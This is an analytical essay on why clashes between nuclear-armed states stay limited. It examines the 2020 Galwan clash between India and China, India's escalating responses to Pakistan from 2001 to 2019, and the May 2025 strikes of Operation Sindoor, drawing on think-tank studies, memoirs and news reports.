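India lost 20 soldiers in one night at Galwan in a clash with China, the stronger nuclear power, yet neither side fired a shot. Fear of nuclear war doesn't easily explain that much restraint, because a rifle shot in an empty valley would have been far below either government's nuclear threshold. If something else held the two armies back, then fights between nuclear powers can stay limited for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons.

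### The disputed ground

China and India have never agreed where the Line of Actual Control (LAC) runs. The Galwan valley is on the edge of Aksai Chin, a high plateau that India claims and China holds. China values the plateau for Highway 219, which links Tibet to Xinjiang. India had recently finished an all-weather road to Daulat Beg Oldi, its northernmost base, which let it move troops to the area much faster. Boehlefeld's *Sticks and Stones* describes a security dilemma, in which each state's defences look to the other like preparations for attack. China responded to the road with trenches, tents and heavy equipment on ground that India regards as its own.

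*Understanding China's Perceptions and Strategy Toward Nuclear Weapons* (Morris and Sood, 2024) recounts three earlier standoffs between the two armies along the border in which no one was killed. In 2013 Chinese soldiers pitched five tents 19 kilometres inside the Line of Actual Control as India draws it. In 2014 a Chinese attempt to build a road at Chumar led India to send a brigade. The Doklam standoff of 2017 lasted 73 days. Each ended within two weeks of a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders, which neither government wanted to spoil. In 2020 the pandemic had stopped such visits, so the leaders had no such deadline for restoring calm.

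China was the stronger side overall. The two countries spent about the same on defence in 1988, but by 2018 China was spending nearly four times as much. But on the border, the Carnegie Endowment's *At a Crossroads?* (2020), by Toby Dalton and Tong Zhao, finds that neither state had clear conventional superiority. India may have had more troops near some disputed spots, while Chinese analysts expected China to make up any shortfall quickly with better roads and railways.

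### The night of 15 June

Soldiers had scuffled since early May, and local commanders agreed in early June to pull back. In India's account, Chinese troops then attacked an Indian party that had gone to check that the Chinese were leaving. China says the Indians crossed the line and attacked first. The two sides fought in the dark with rocks and with wooden clubs wrapped in barbed wire. Liu's *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks?* gives India's losses as 20 dead and 76 injured. These were the first deaths in fighting on the line in 45 years. China also captured ten Indian soldiers and returned them 48 hours later.

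China gave no death toll for eight months. On 19 February 2021 its state media named four dead soldiers, one of whom had died crossing the river to help the others, according to Janes' *China reveals four PLA soldiers died in June 2020 border clash*. American intelligence reportedly put the number at 35, and an Australian newspaper, The Klaxon, claimed in 2022 that at least 38 had drowned. Neither of these much higher estimates came with evidence others could check, but China's long silence makes its official figure hard to trust too. If the higher numbers are right, China lost more men than India and still did not escalate, which would make its restraint more impressive.

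### A ban on gunfire older than India's declared arsenal

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that the soldiers at Galwan carried guns but followed a long-standing practice of not using them in face-offs.

That practice rests on two agreements, dated 7 September 1993 and 29 November 1996 (Singh, *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China*). The first committed both states to respect the LAC until they settled the border. It required soldiers who crossed the line to go back when the other side warned them, and required the two sides to jointly check any stretch where they disagreed about its position. The second called for limits on tanks, large howitzers and missiles near the line, and barred military aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of it without notice.

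Article VI of the 1996 agreement bars either side from opening fire, setting off explosions or hunting with guns "within two kilometers from the line of actual control", in the text Firstpost quotes. The same sentence bans hazardous chemicals, so it reads more like a rule for managing a tense border in peacetime than a law of war. In the text Rediff published, the article's stated aim was "preventing dangerous military activities".

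Another article forbids the two armies to attack each other. At Galwan they broke that rule but kept the narrower ban on gunfire, even as men were being beaten to death. The ban on gunfire is probably easier to keep because everyone nearby can hear a shot, while without an agreed map neither side can prove that the other crossed the line.

Boehlefeld traces the agreements to a scare in 1987, when an Indian exercise alarmed Chinese commanders, and thinks that being nuclear-capable gave both states a reason to avoid another. That was probably not the main reason, because China had little cause to fear Indian nuclear weapons when it accepted the ban on gunfire. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, but it did not declare itself a nuclear-weapon state until May 1998, 18 months after the ban.

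China had also chosen not to press its advantage against India in 1962, before either country had nuclear weapons. It routed the Indian army in a month, then declared a ceasefire and withdrew in the east while keeping Aksai Chin. Nuclear weapons played no part in that decision. But the 1962 war was far larger than any fight between the two countries since, so nuclear weapons may still have helped keep the later ones small.

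### Tanks, heights and warning shots

After Galwan, India reportedly changed its rules of engagement to let its troops use firearms near the Line of Actual Control. On the night of 29–30 August, specialised Indian troops also seized heights south of Pangong Tso, a lake that the line crosses. ThePrint first reported the operation.

China sent tanks towards the heights on 31 August. The Caravan's *Naravane's Moment of Truth* quotes an account of the evening from the unreleased memoir of General M. M. Naravane, then India's army chief. His orders were not to open fire "till cleared from the very top". He telephoned the defence minister, the foreign minister, the national security adviser and the chief of defence staff to ask each of them what his orders were. By 9.10 pm the tanks were less than a kilometre from the pass at Rechin La. The defence minister eventually told him to do whatever he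 thought appropriate. ThePrint reports that Indian artillery was ready to fire, but that a call on the hotline between the two armies ended the crisis.

Naravane's orders suggest that the new rules covered self-defence with small arms and did not let commanders shell tanks. In extracts that Indian newspapers printed in 2023, he remembers worrying about the pandemic, the weak economy, broken supply chains, which countries would support India and whether Pakistan would join in. He does not list nuclear weapons among these worries. However, he was deciding for the weaker side, and no comparable Chinese account exists. His claim that China "blinked first" is also one general's opinion.

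On 7 September each side accused the other of firing warning shots near the same heights. Whoever fired broke the 1996 ban, yet neither army responded by shooting at the other's troops, so the ban was not the only thing preventing a shooting war.

At the peak, more than 100,000 soldiers faced each other, with artillery and armour behind them. China never went beyond clubs, a tank advance and possibly some warning shots. It stopped at a lower level of force than the stronger side did in any of the other three fights, even though it had brought up enough weapons for a real battle.

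### The case that nuclear weapons hardly mattered

In 2020 neither China nor India put its nuclear forces on alert or made nuclear threats. In a study for the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, Morris and Sood examined how China sees nuclear crises. They moved its clashes with India to an appendix because they had found nothing noteworthy in them about nuclear signalling or escalation.

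Their appendix gives two reasons. First, neither India nor China sees the other as a threat to its existence, and both have a no-first-use policy and give nuclear weapons a limited role. Second, the disputed land in the west is marginal to India and the disputed land in the east is marginal to China, which is why proposals to swap claims have come up since the 1960s. Sood adds that India has tried to stop Chinese advances by building up conventional forces in the area, so it has not needed to make nuclear threats to do so.

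Dalton and Zhao heard similar views from a dozen Chinese academics, researchers and officers. They believed that a large country rarely faces a threat to its survival and so has no need to use nuclear weapons. They thought the mountains would make it hard for a border fight to grow into a fast, large-scale war. They also expected that neither army could quickly overwhelm the other, which would reduce the pressure to escalate. One wondered, though, what would happen if India faced "territorial defeat".

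The interviews took place in late 2019, so they show how Chinese specialists thought about India in general, but not what Xi Jinping or his generals considered during the clash in June 2020. The specialists may also enjoy dismissing the arsenal of a country they regard as ten years behind their own.

The most convincing explanation is that the stakes were low. India could not have credibly threatened to start a nuclear war over a few kilometres of uninhabited valley, even without its no-first-use policy, so the policy probably explains less than Chinese and Indian officials suggest. Terrain is also a weaker explanation. Both armies brought tanks to the mountains and kept tens of thousands of men there through the winter. China could also have hit Indian bases with missiles and aircraft without a ground advance, so the mountains don't explain why it chose not to.

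In *After the Border Clash, Will China-India Competition Go Nuclear?*, Dalton, Zhao and Gupta (2020) disagree. Rukmani Gupta, a defence analyst in New Delhi, calls the two countries' nuclear status "an unspoken factor" that gives both another reason to avoid a war. She also points out that the Chinese experts contradict themselves by maintaining both that India's nuclear weapons play no role in the relationship and that nuclear weapons make it more stable.

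Boehlefeld worries about inadvertent escalation, in which a conventional attack hits or seems to threaten nuclear forces. India and China both have missiles that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and India also has aircraft that can deliver either. Dalton and Zhao cite India's Ambala air base and Chinese missile sites near Korla in Xinjiang as examples. A conventional strike on either could look like the start of an attempt to disarm the country that was hit. Gupta thinks the danger is remote because China's nuclear-capable missile bases are far from the Line of Actual Control (LAC).

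Whether she is right depends on the size of the war. Infantry fighting in Ladakh would not reach Ambala or Korla, but an air and missile campaign might. So nuclear risk could limit a large war between China and India, even though it had little to do with why soldiers at Galwan used clubs.

### Missile videos that India may have missed

China may have tried to use its nuclear forces to put pressure on India. An article from the Stimson Center describes two videos from early 2021. A state-affiliated outlet released the first on 19 February. It shows soldiers of China's Rocket Force pledging to defend the country, over pictures of nuclear-capable missiles. The soldiers mention "Karakorum", the Chinese army's term for the region opposite eastern Ladakh. In the second, broadcast on state television on 26 March, a crew wearing radiation masks prepares a DF-31AG, a road-mobile intercontinental missile,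 at 4,000 metres and minus 20 degrees. Talks on further withdrawals had just stalled, and the article concludes that China wanted to push Indian troops into pulling back.

There is no evidence that Indian leaders noticed either video. This is dangerous, according to the article, because a government that thinks it has sent a warning may misjudge what its rival does next.

The evidence that these were signals to India is weak. The first video appeared on the day that China named its dead from Galwan, so it could easily have been part of a patriotic campaign for a home audience. The argument that the second was a signal relies partly on the claim that a DF-31AG in Qinghai, the province where the exercise probably took place, could not reach San Francisco and so must be for targets such as India. But American estimates usually put the missile's range at about 11,000 kilometres, and San Francisco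 is roughly 10,600 kilometres away. Gupta's example is a little stronger. In 2020 Chinese media reported that H-6 bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, were training in a "plateau region".

Even if China meant all of this for India, it resembled the Soviet broadcasts that Mao ignored in the spring of 1969. Moscow followed those broadcasts by attacking and by sounding out foreign governments. China did neither, and India did not give way on the points still in dispute.

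### What China gained

Both armies moved back from most of the places where they had faced each other, but this did not restore the position of April 2020. By September 2022, each had withdrawn a few kilometres at Galwan, on the north bank of Pangong Tso, on the heights to the south, and at Gogra and another patrol point (Centre for Policy Research, 2022). India therefore gave up the heights it had seized, and the gaps between the armies became buffer zones that neither side patrols. The think tank concluded that China had permanently changed the status quo and that India had stopped insisting that it be restored.

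Buffer zones keep both sides out, but India lost more where a zone covers land its soldiers used to patrol. In early 2023 a senior police officer in Ladakh reported that Indian forces were no longer present at 26 of 65 patrol points between the Karakoram Pass and Chumar. Indian officials replied that the country had lost no territory. Both statements can be true, since a state can lose the use of land without giving up its claim to it.

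Part of this proved reversible. In October 2024, a day before the BRICS summit in Russia, India announced an arrangement with China on patrolling. Indian soldiers soon resumed patrols at Depsang and Demchok, the last two places in dispute, but the arrangement left the older buffer zones in place. According to an Indian defence ministry report cited in Tibetan Review's *Despite troop reduction in Tibet border, China alleged to advance* (2026), China significantly cut its forces along the LAC in 2025, but ten brigade-sized forces remained.

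Friction has since moved east to Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, where people began reporting sightings of Chinese soldiers and graffiti in July 2026. Villagers near Taksing say that Chinese troops have occupied their grazing grounds and cut them off from their yaks, but this claim is unverified (BBC, cited in Mehta, *'We Want To Take Our Land Back'*, 2026). The state's home minister had dismissed similar allegations in July (The New Indian Express, *'Social media rumours'*, 2026). India's foreign ministry blames Chinese troops for leaving their established patrol routes, while China says its patrols comply with the border agreements (Free Press Journal, *China Responds To Reports Of India-China Border Face-Offs In Arunachal Pradesh*, 2026).

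Generals from both armies began talks on 6 September, six days before Xi arrived in New Delhi for another BRICS summit. By late November, a source told Bhattacharjya (2026) that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground (*India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions*).

### Small gains and what they cost

The Wire reports that Naravane accuses China of "salami slicing tactics", meaning that it takes territory in pieces too small to fight over. He gives Bhutan as another example. The 2017 Doklam standoff ended with both armies leaving the site, and many Indians called it a victory. By the end of that year, satellite images showed new Chinese helipads, a radar station and munitions stores on the northern part of the plateau.

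The attacker can take one ridge or pasture with almost no nuclear risk, because nobody would believe a nuclear threat over so little land, and the same reasoning applies to the next piece. Boehlefeld thinks Galwan confirmed for China that taking land this way works against a nuclear-armed state. She expects the victims to want nuclear postures that threaten a response even to small incursions, though such a threat would be no easier to believe.

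She also argues that a state can hold its gains behind a "nuclear shield", because the victim fears the larger war needed to recover them. Kargil weakens this argument, because Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not stop India from retaking the heights. India could beat Pakistan in the mountains but was much less sure of beating China. The Line of Control was also on agreed maps, so other governments knew who had crossed it. China's conventional strength and the undemarcated border probably protected its gains in 2020 more than its nuclear weapons did.

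The unclear border also helped India avoid escalating. Narendra Modi, the prime minister, promised to defend the frontier but at times denied that there had been any incursion. He could deny it because the border had never been drawn, whereas he could not have denied an incursion into a town.

Taking land in small advances carries little nuclear risk but has other drawbacks. China kept nearly 50,000 soldiers on freezing slopes for years, and India matched them. India banned hundreds of Chinese apps and drew closer to the United States, a shift Chinese analysts had especially wanted to prevent. In late 2020 India, the United States and Japan brought Australia into their joint naval exercise. Gupta concludes that India should challenge every small advance immediately, which would make the next one harder for China.

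Taking territory in small slices is also slow. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each slice is 50 square kilometres and that India would consider nuclear weapons only after losing 50,000. China could take a thousand slices before India reached that point, but at one every three years, roughly the rate of serious standoffs since 2013, this would take 3,000 years. A state that wants only a better position on a remote frontier may find small gains the least risky use of its superiority. One that wants a province or a change of government would have to use far more force and face the nuclear risk that China avoided in Ladakh.

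A settled border would make even small gains harder. The two governments discussed border delimitation in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *India, China discuss peace along LAC, border delimitation* (2026). If they agree on a line, a Chinese patrol that crosses it will be as easy to identify as the Pakistani troops at Kargil were.

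## How India's responses to attacks grew from 2001 to 2019

India was stronger than Pakistan and used more force against it over time. In 2002 it massed about half a million troops on the border but never attacked. In 2019 it bombed a target well outside Kashmir. India may only have found smaller attacks it was willing to make, since the war it prepared for in 2002 was far bigger than anything it did in 2016 or 2019. Many Indians conclude instead that their country had pushed back the limit set by Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

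### The mobilisation of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen attacked India's parliament while ministers and scores of members were inside. India blamed two Pakistan-based groups, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, demanded that Pakistan shut them down, and sent its army to the border. Pakistan sent its army too, and eventually nearly a million soldiers faced each other.

How India intended to use its army is still unclear. Stolar interviewed several of the people in charge for *To the Brink* (2008), the fullest account. Brajesh Mishra, the national security adviser, told him that the cabinet's security committee had unanimously decided to cross both the Line of Control and the international border, and that "it would have been all out war". An officer in Punjab said his troops had orders to go in around 11 January. Yet Jaswant Singh, the foreign minister, said there had been no risk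 of a full war or even of a crossing. Vikram Sood, who ran India's foreign intelligence agency, thought only a short, limited war was possible and did not know Mishra had a bigger one in mind.

The army did not want a small operation. Its chief, General Padmanabhan, later called air strikes on militant camps "totally futile" and said the way to punish an enemy was to destroy his weapons and take his territory. Officers assumed India would also attack the roads and railways joining Pakistan's main cities, most of which run within 100 miles of the border. Such a war could have met three of Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use at once by taking land, destroying forces and strangling the economy.

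January was the best moment for India to attack, because Pakistan had sent two army corps to the Afghan border to help the Americans hunt for al-Qaeda. But American officials asked India to wait for a speech by President Musharraf. On 12 January he promised to stop militants from using Pakistan as a base, and India postponed the attack. Dawn reports that Mishra later put the chance of war that week at 90 per cent.

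On 14 May gunmen killed at least 30 people at an army camp in Kaluchak, many of them soldiers' wives and children. India prepared to attack again, but by then Pakistan had moved its troops back and dug in. One Indian officer thought the army would now need 10 to 20 more days of fighting to get the same result. Pakistan test-fired several nuclear-capable missiles in late May, and Musharraf repeated his promises in a speech on the 27th. Mishra thought the speech had ended the crisis, but Singh called it "disappointing and dangerous" the next day. In June Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, brought Delhi a pledge from Musharraf to end infiltration permanently, and India began to stand down.

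### Why India did not cross in 2002

Sood quotes Mishra as later explaining that if India crossed the line or the Punjab border, "there is bound to be an all-out war". Mishra was fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons, but doubted it would use them. He had sounded more relaxed in a May 2003 interview, which Outlook's *'We Are Too Large To Be Destroyed'* reprints. He said then that the government had not expected a nuclear conflict, because Pakistan knew India could wipe it out.

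Sources disagree about how much Pakistan's nuclear weapons restrained India. Ganguly and Devin Hagerty, whom Stolar quotes, hold that fear of a nuclear threat was "paramount" in Indian minds. The Deccan Herald repeats a retired general's story that Vajpayee refused to send troops across the border because he thought Musharraf was mad and might do anything. But Singh wrote in his memoirs that "a nuclear dimension just did not exist", and a January 2003 Indian account in Rediff also denies that Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back. A 2025 paper from CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, blames the nuclear scare largely on the United States and the international media.

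Musharraf's own account suggests the danger was real. He told a Japanese newspaper that he had considered using nuclear weapons, according to Scroll's *Ex-Pakistani PM Pervez Musharraf considered using nuclear weapons against India in 2001*. He also said that neither country had warheads on its missiles and getting them ready would have taken a day or two.

The story about Vajpayee is hearsay. Indian officials who deny any fear have a reason to do so, since a country that admits to being deterred invites more threats. Mishra's comments to Stolar best explain the record. He said that India was reluctant but willing to fight, and took "any opportunity" to postpone. Musharraf twice made promises, with American backing, that offered India some of what it wanted without a war. Nuclear risk was one reason war looked so damaging, but India also had no smaller operation that its army thought worth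 carrying out.

### What the mobilisation cost

The mobilisation cost India about 65 billion rupees, or $1.5 billion. *Prakaram Cost Put At Rs 6,500 Crore* (Phadnis, 2003) lists wear on equipment as the largest item, at 13 billion rupees. India also had to clear a million landmines. Musharraf estimated Pakistan's cost at $1.4 billion.

George Fernandes, the defence minister, told parliament that 798 soldiers had died in the standoff by July 2003 (Dawn, *798 Indian troops died in standoff*, 2003). This is more than India lost in the Kargil war. Krishnan and Dogra's *Burden Of Peace* gives a lower figure of 387 dead up to April 2003. Of these, 109 died in accidents, 104 from physical or mental strain, 99 from enemy action and 75 from mines. The lower figure excludes another 285 soldiers who died in terrorist attacks, which explains most of the gap.

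Accounts also differ on what India got in return. Sood writes that infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 per cent by late June 2002. A year later Mishra said of Musharraf's promises that "nothing has been delivered". Singh eventually said he "would certainly not defend" the operation, according to Dawn's *Jaswant disowns military build-up along Pakistan border in 2002*.

### Restraint after Mumbai

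In late November 2008 ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen landed in Mumbai by boat and attacked the city for three days. Sood gives the death toll as 174, including 26 foreigners. Although India captured one attacker and intercepted calls between the gunmen and their handlers, which pointed to Pakistan's military intelligence service, India used no force against Pakistan.

Shivshankar Menon, India's foreign secretary at the time, later wrote that "more was to be gained from not attacking Pakistan than from attacking it". In The Wire's *What India Did After 26/11 and How It Served the Country*, he argues that an attack would have turned a clear case of Pakistani guilt into another quarrel between India and Pakistan, and would have helped those in Pakistan's army who wanted the world to see a confrontation between two nuclear states.

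Sood heard two other explanations from people who were in Delhi then. Some thought Pakistan's policy of using nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others said India could not hit Lashkar's headquarters and leaders without killing civilians. Shankar Roychowdhury, a former army chief cited in a Belfer Center brief, said the nuclear threat had kept India from seriously considering a conventional strike. He had retired in 1997, so Menon was closer to the decision.

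Pakistan had no Indian attack to respond to. It arrested Lashkar leaders, warned that it would respond to any Indian strike, and hinted to Washington that it might move troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. That threat occupied American officials, who needed those troops on the Afghan border. India won wide condemnation of Pakistan and international monitoring of its terrorist financing. Sood calls these results real but partial.

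### Cold Start and Nasr

After 2002, Indian officers and scholars looked for a way to attack before Pakistan could get ready and before Washington could step in. In the mobilisation, India's main attacking forces had taken over a month to reach the border, while Pakistan's had a shorter distance to travel. The best-known proposal was Cold Start, in which brigade-sized groups of mixed forces would cross the border quickly, make shallow attacks and stop before they threatened Pakistan's survival. The idea was that Pakistan's leaders would have no reason to use nuclear weapons if they understood how limited the aim was.

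India never officially adopted Cold Start and did not use it after the Mumbai attacks. The Belfer Center brief warned that such a posture would put the region on a "permanent crisis footing". Pakistan took the idea seriously, or at least found it useful, and developed the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometres. It also widened its nuclear policy into full spectrum deterrence.

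Pakistan meant the Nasr to deter the limited invasions planned under Cold Start. Few people would believe that Pakistan would destroy Delhi, and then lose its own cities, because some Indian tanks had advanced a few miles. A small nuclear strike on those tanks is easier to imagine. But Sood points out that India does not distinguish between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, so it would treat a Nasr strike as a reason for nuclear retaliation. Pakistan would still have to choose between accepting the Indian advance and risking its cities. The Nasr therefore makes Pakistan's nuclear threat more believable, but by less than the missile's short range suggests.

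ThePrint's *Operation Parakram* (2019) describes 2002 as India's missed chance, partly because Pakistan had no tactical nuclear weapons then. Such weapons make a ground attack riskier, since tanks and infantry inside Pakistan are an obvious target. They are much less useful against soldiers who return before dawn or aircraft that leave within minutes. This is probably one reason India's next two attacks were a raid and an air strike, although neither shows that India had given up on Cold Start.

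### The raids of 2016

On 18 September 2016, four militants attacked an army camp at Uri in Kashmir and killed 19 soldiers. According to Sood, India considered four military options: raids on the "launch pads" just across the Line of Control, where militants gather before crossing; commando raids or precision missile strikes on more distant camps; attacks on the Pakistani guns that cover infiltrators; and strikes to kill militant leaders. Attacking the guns would have killed Pakistani soldiers, and strikes on the leaders might have killed civilians.

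The government chose the first option, for which the regional commander had already trained teams. On the night of 28 September, five teams crossed the line along a front of more than 150 kilometres and returned without losing anyone. India then told Pakistan's army that the operation was over and announced it to the press a few hours later.

Pakistan denied that any rad had taken place. It attributed the deaths of two of its soldiers that night to ordinary shelling, which spared it from having to retaliate. India published no evidence, so both governments could maintain their accounts. Neither made nuclear threats, and the United States stayed out.

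Indian troops had crossed the Line of Control on small secret raids before, so the main change in 2016 was that India announced one publicly. This mattered because voters, and not just the Pakistani army, now knew about the raid and would expect the government to respond at least as strongly to the next attack.

### The air strike at Balakot

The next attack came on 14 February 2019, when a Kashmiri militant drove a car bomb into a convoy at Pulwama and killed 46 members of the security forces. Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. With an election less than two months away, the Indian government promised to retaliate. It chose a precision strike on a distant camp, a larger version of an option it had passed over in 2016.

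On 26 February, twelve Mirage 2000 jets bombed what India called a Jaish training camp near Balakot, in a Pakistani province outside Kashmir. They spent about four minutes in Pakistani airspace. India stressed that the target was "non-military". Pakistan said the bombs had landed on an empty hillside, and Lalwani and Hanfling (2019), in *The Kargil War*, acknowledge that the strike may not have hit anything.

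Pakistan responded the next morning. Its aircraft crossed the Line of Control and bombed open ground, and in the air battle that followed they shot down an Indian fighter. Pakistan captured the pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman, after he parachuted into Pakistani-held territory. India also shot down one of its own helicopters by mistake, killing six soldiers and a civilian. On 28 February, Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister, announced that he would return the pilot as a "peace gesture", and Varthaman returned to India the next evening.

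The captured Indian pilot was lucky to survive. Lalwani and Hanfling think India would arguably have escalated further if he had died in custody, or if he had landed on the Indian side and left Pakistan with nobody to return. Neither government had planned for a captured pilot, but his return gave both a way to stop.

### Pompeo's nuclear alarm

Mike Pompeo, who was American secretary of state during the crisis, wrote in 2023 that it had come close to nuclear war. In his account, which Sood summarises, Indian officials told him that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and that India was considering its own escalation. Pakistan's army chief told the Americans that India had moved its nuclear weapons first. Pompeo says it took his team "a few hours" to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

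There is good reason to doubt that the danger was so acute. Pompeo was praising his own team, and his evidence, as Sood tells it, is what each government said about the other when each wanted Washington to restrain its rival. Pakistan's spokesman had already drawn attention to a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and its foreign secretary had interrupted a briefing for Western ambassadors to report that an Indian missile unit was moving towards the border. Even if that report was true, the unit was not necessarily nuclear, because the shortest-range version of India's Prithvi missile carried only conventional warheads by 2019.

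Sood suspects some exaggeration but still thinks American intervention was critical. Lalwani and Hanfling, writing within months of the crisis, saw little outside involvement and gave more credit to luck. They didn't have Pompeo's account, which at least shows that he and John Bolton, the national security adviser, were phoning both sides. If Indian officials sincerely believed what they told Pompeo, the night was dangerous even though nobody was preparing to launch, because such a mistaken belief could start a war.

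### Whether India called a bluff

Indian politicians said that Balakot had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff. Their argument has some force. India bombed the Pakistani mainland despite Pakistan's policy of full spectrum deterrence, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. If Pakistan hoped that the policy would prevent any Indian attack, the policy failed.

But one raid on a militant camp falls far short of anything on Kidwai's list. India also avoided military targets, which suggests it did not think Pakistan's threats were empty.

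Kidwai drew the opposite conclusion. In 2020 he said that Pakistan's response had "restored strategic stability and no new normal was allowed to prevail". India did stop after 27 February, as he would expect, but it may have done so because Pakistan held an Indian pilot and then returned him, or because Washington was pressing both sides. Pakistan also responded with its air force, so Balakot is stronger evidence that its conventional defences restrained India than that its nuclear weapons did. Any stability Pakistan restored did not last, since India struck again in May 2025 on a much larger scale. Sood, who spoke to senior Indian policymakers, calls Kidwai's view "much too sanguine" and thinks it ignores the pressure on an Indian government just before an election.

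### What had changed by 2019

India became more willing to use force, but not because the attacks grew larger. It took no military action after 174 people died in Mumbai in 2008, but sent troops across the Line of Control after losing 19 soldiers at Uri in 2016.

Precision weapons explain part of the change. In 2008 some officials thought India could not hit Lashkar's leaders cleanly, but by 2019 the government was confident enough to try a similar strike from the air. That confidence may have mattered more than the weapons' actual accuracy, since Lalwani and Hanfling judge that India greatly overestimated what it could do. The 2016 raids, however, needed no new technology, and India could have sent soldiers on foot to a few launch pads in 2008.

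Domestic politics explains more. Narendra Modi won power in 2014 promising a tougher foreign policy, and his government wanted people to see it retaliate. Lalwani and Hanfling think that in 2019 both governments took risks mainly to satisfy their own publics, which would explain why Pakistan bombed empty ground. An approaching election alone is not enough, because the government of 2008 faced one within months and still held back. Modi's government, however, expected to gain from a visible attack, which Menon had thought would do more harm than good. India also had less reason to fear the isolation that had worried Menon, because Western governments did not criticise the 2016 raids.

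In the terms of the earlier model, the gain from using force (*b*) rose and its political downside (*c*) fell. Evidence that the nuclear term (*kL*) fell is much harder to find. Pakistan had more ways to use nuclear weapons in 2019 than in 2002. Indian leaders also say that they did not expect nuclear use even in 2002, when they were planning to seize territory and destroy much of Pakistan's army. If so, the raids and the air strike were far below the level of force at which they would have expected nuclear use, and India's stopping point could rise without any change in that level.

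That conclusion depends on believing what those leaders said after the danger had passed. If they were more frightened in 2002 than they admit, India's estimate of the risk may have dropped since then, and Balakot would have lowered it further. Nobody in Delhi knew before 2019 how a nuclear-armed Pakistan would answer an air strike on its mainland, and in that one case it sent a few jets to bomb a field.

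## What India and Pakistan struck in May 2025 and what they left alone

In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air bases, radars and command posts, the kinds of targets it had avoided in 2019. The campaign, Operation Sindoor, is the best evidence so far of how much bombing a nuclear-armed state will tolerate, although the two governments still disagree about much of what happened. Clary's Stimson Center paper separates what debris and satellite images confirm from what officials said. Adrien Fontanellaz, a Swiss military historian, published a detailed study in January 2026, which Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise* summarises in French.

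### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

Many survivors of the Pahalgam attack on 22 April said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India published little evidence linking Pakistan to the group, but most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of backing militants, according to Clary. Pakistan called the attack a false flag operation and offered to join an investigation. India refused. Some former Indian officials told McClafferty that India had distrusted such offers since cooperation failed after the 2008 Mumbai attack.

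India began planning a military response on 23 April. That day it also suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers both countries depend on. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war. Pakistan had two weeks to prepare for an attack. By 1 May, officials in Pakistani-administered Kashmir had closed religious schools that India might bomb.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist camps. The army hit seven in or near Kashmir with guided artillery shells and drones, reportedly including the SkyStriker, which carries a warhead and circles before diving onto its target (Layton, in *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, 2025). The air force attacked the other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur in Pakistani Punjab. Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed had used these places for decades, and many had thought them too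 sensitive for India to attack, since most of Pakistan's political and military leaders come from Punjab.

India's air force used French SCALP cruise missiles and HAMMER glide bombs. Debris suggests it also fired BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. India had never fired cruise missiles at Pakistan before, and had not struck so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war.

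India said it had killed over 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said the dead were 40 civilians, 15 of them children. Clary doubts that many militants were still at the sites after so much warning. He reads the strikes as a message that no part of Pakistan was off limits, and thinks they did little direct damage to the militant groups.

### The air battle of 7 May

India says it told Pakistan over the army hotline that it had spared military sites. Pakistan attacked Indian aircraft anyway. Akhtar writes in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* that more than 40 Pakistani fighters faced more than 80 Indian ones. Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10C fighters carried the PL-15, a Chinese air-to-air missile with a range of about 200 kilometres, so their pilots could shoot at aircraft far across the border.

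Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, describes how Pakistan may have shot down the Indian aircraft. An Erieye radar plane tracks the target and sends its position to the missile in flight. The fighter that launched the missile can keep its own radar off, so the Indian pilot may get no warning until late in the missile's flight. Other analysts think Pakistan's Chinese-made HQ-9 ground-launched missiles brought down some or all of the aircraft, and Clary does not rule out that Indian fire hit Indian aircraft.

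Pakistani sources disagree about how many aircraft India lost. Akhtar says five, the Pakistani military told reporters six, and Ali (2025), writing for a Pakistani air-power think tank, says seven, including four French-built Rafales. The physical evidence supports a lower number. The Washington Post found three crash sites in India and identified a Rafale and a Mirage 2000 among the wrecks. Video of a possible fourth site appeared later. Fontanellaz counts at least three losses and says the third was either a MiG-29 or a Su-30.

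The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, concluded from missile wreckage that the export version of the PL-15 "may have contributed to the losses", The Wire reports. India was slow to admit "initial losses" and had still not given a number by October 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

India also says it shot down at least five Pakistani jets and an early-warning aircraft. Fontanellaz reports India's claim that an S-400, its Russian-made air-defence system, hit an Erieye early-warning aircraft from nearly 300 kilometres away. Aircraft shot down at that range would have crashed in Pakistan, where India could not photograph the wreckage, so the lack of pictures is weaker evidence against the claims than it would be if the aircraft had crashed in India. Even so, the claims have little support beyond official statements.

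### What sparing Pakistan's air defences cost

Air forces usually start a campaign like this by jamming or destroying the enemy's radars and missile batteries. India didn't, which left its aircraft within reach of Pakistan's defences. Clary thinks an attack on the air defences might have killed Pakistani soldiers and undermined India's claim to be punishing only terrorists. An Indian defence attaché later said publicly that India had lost aircraft because of political limits on hitting military sites. Senior Indian commanders denied any political interference.

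Ladwig found no direct evidence of an order to spare the air defences. He infers one from India's choice of targets on the first night and its decision not to retaliate immediately for the aircraft it lost. Fontanellaz thinks politicians set only the general aims and the armed forces may have chosen the limits themselves. On either account, India accepted a military risk to keep the fight small.

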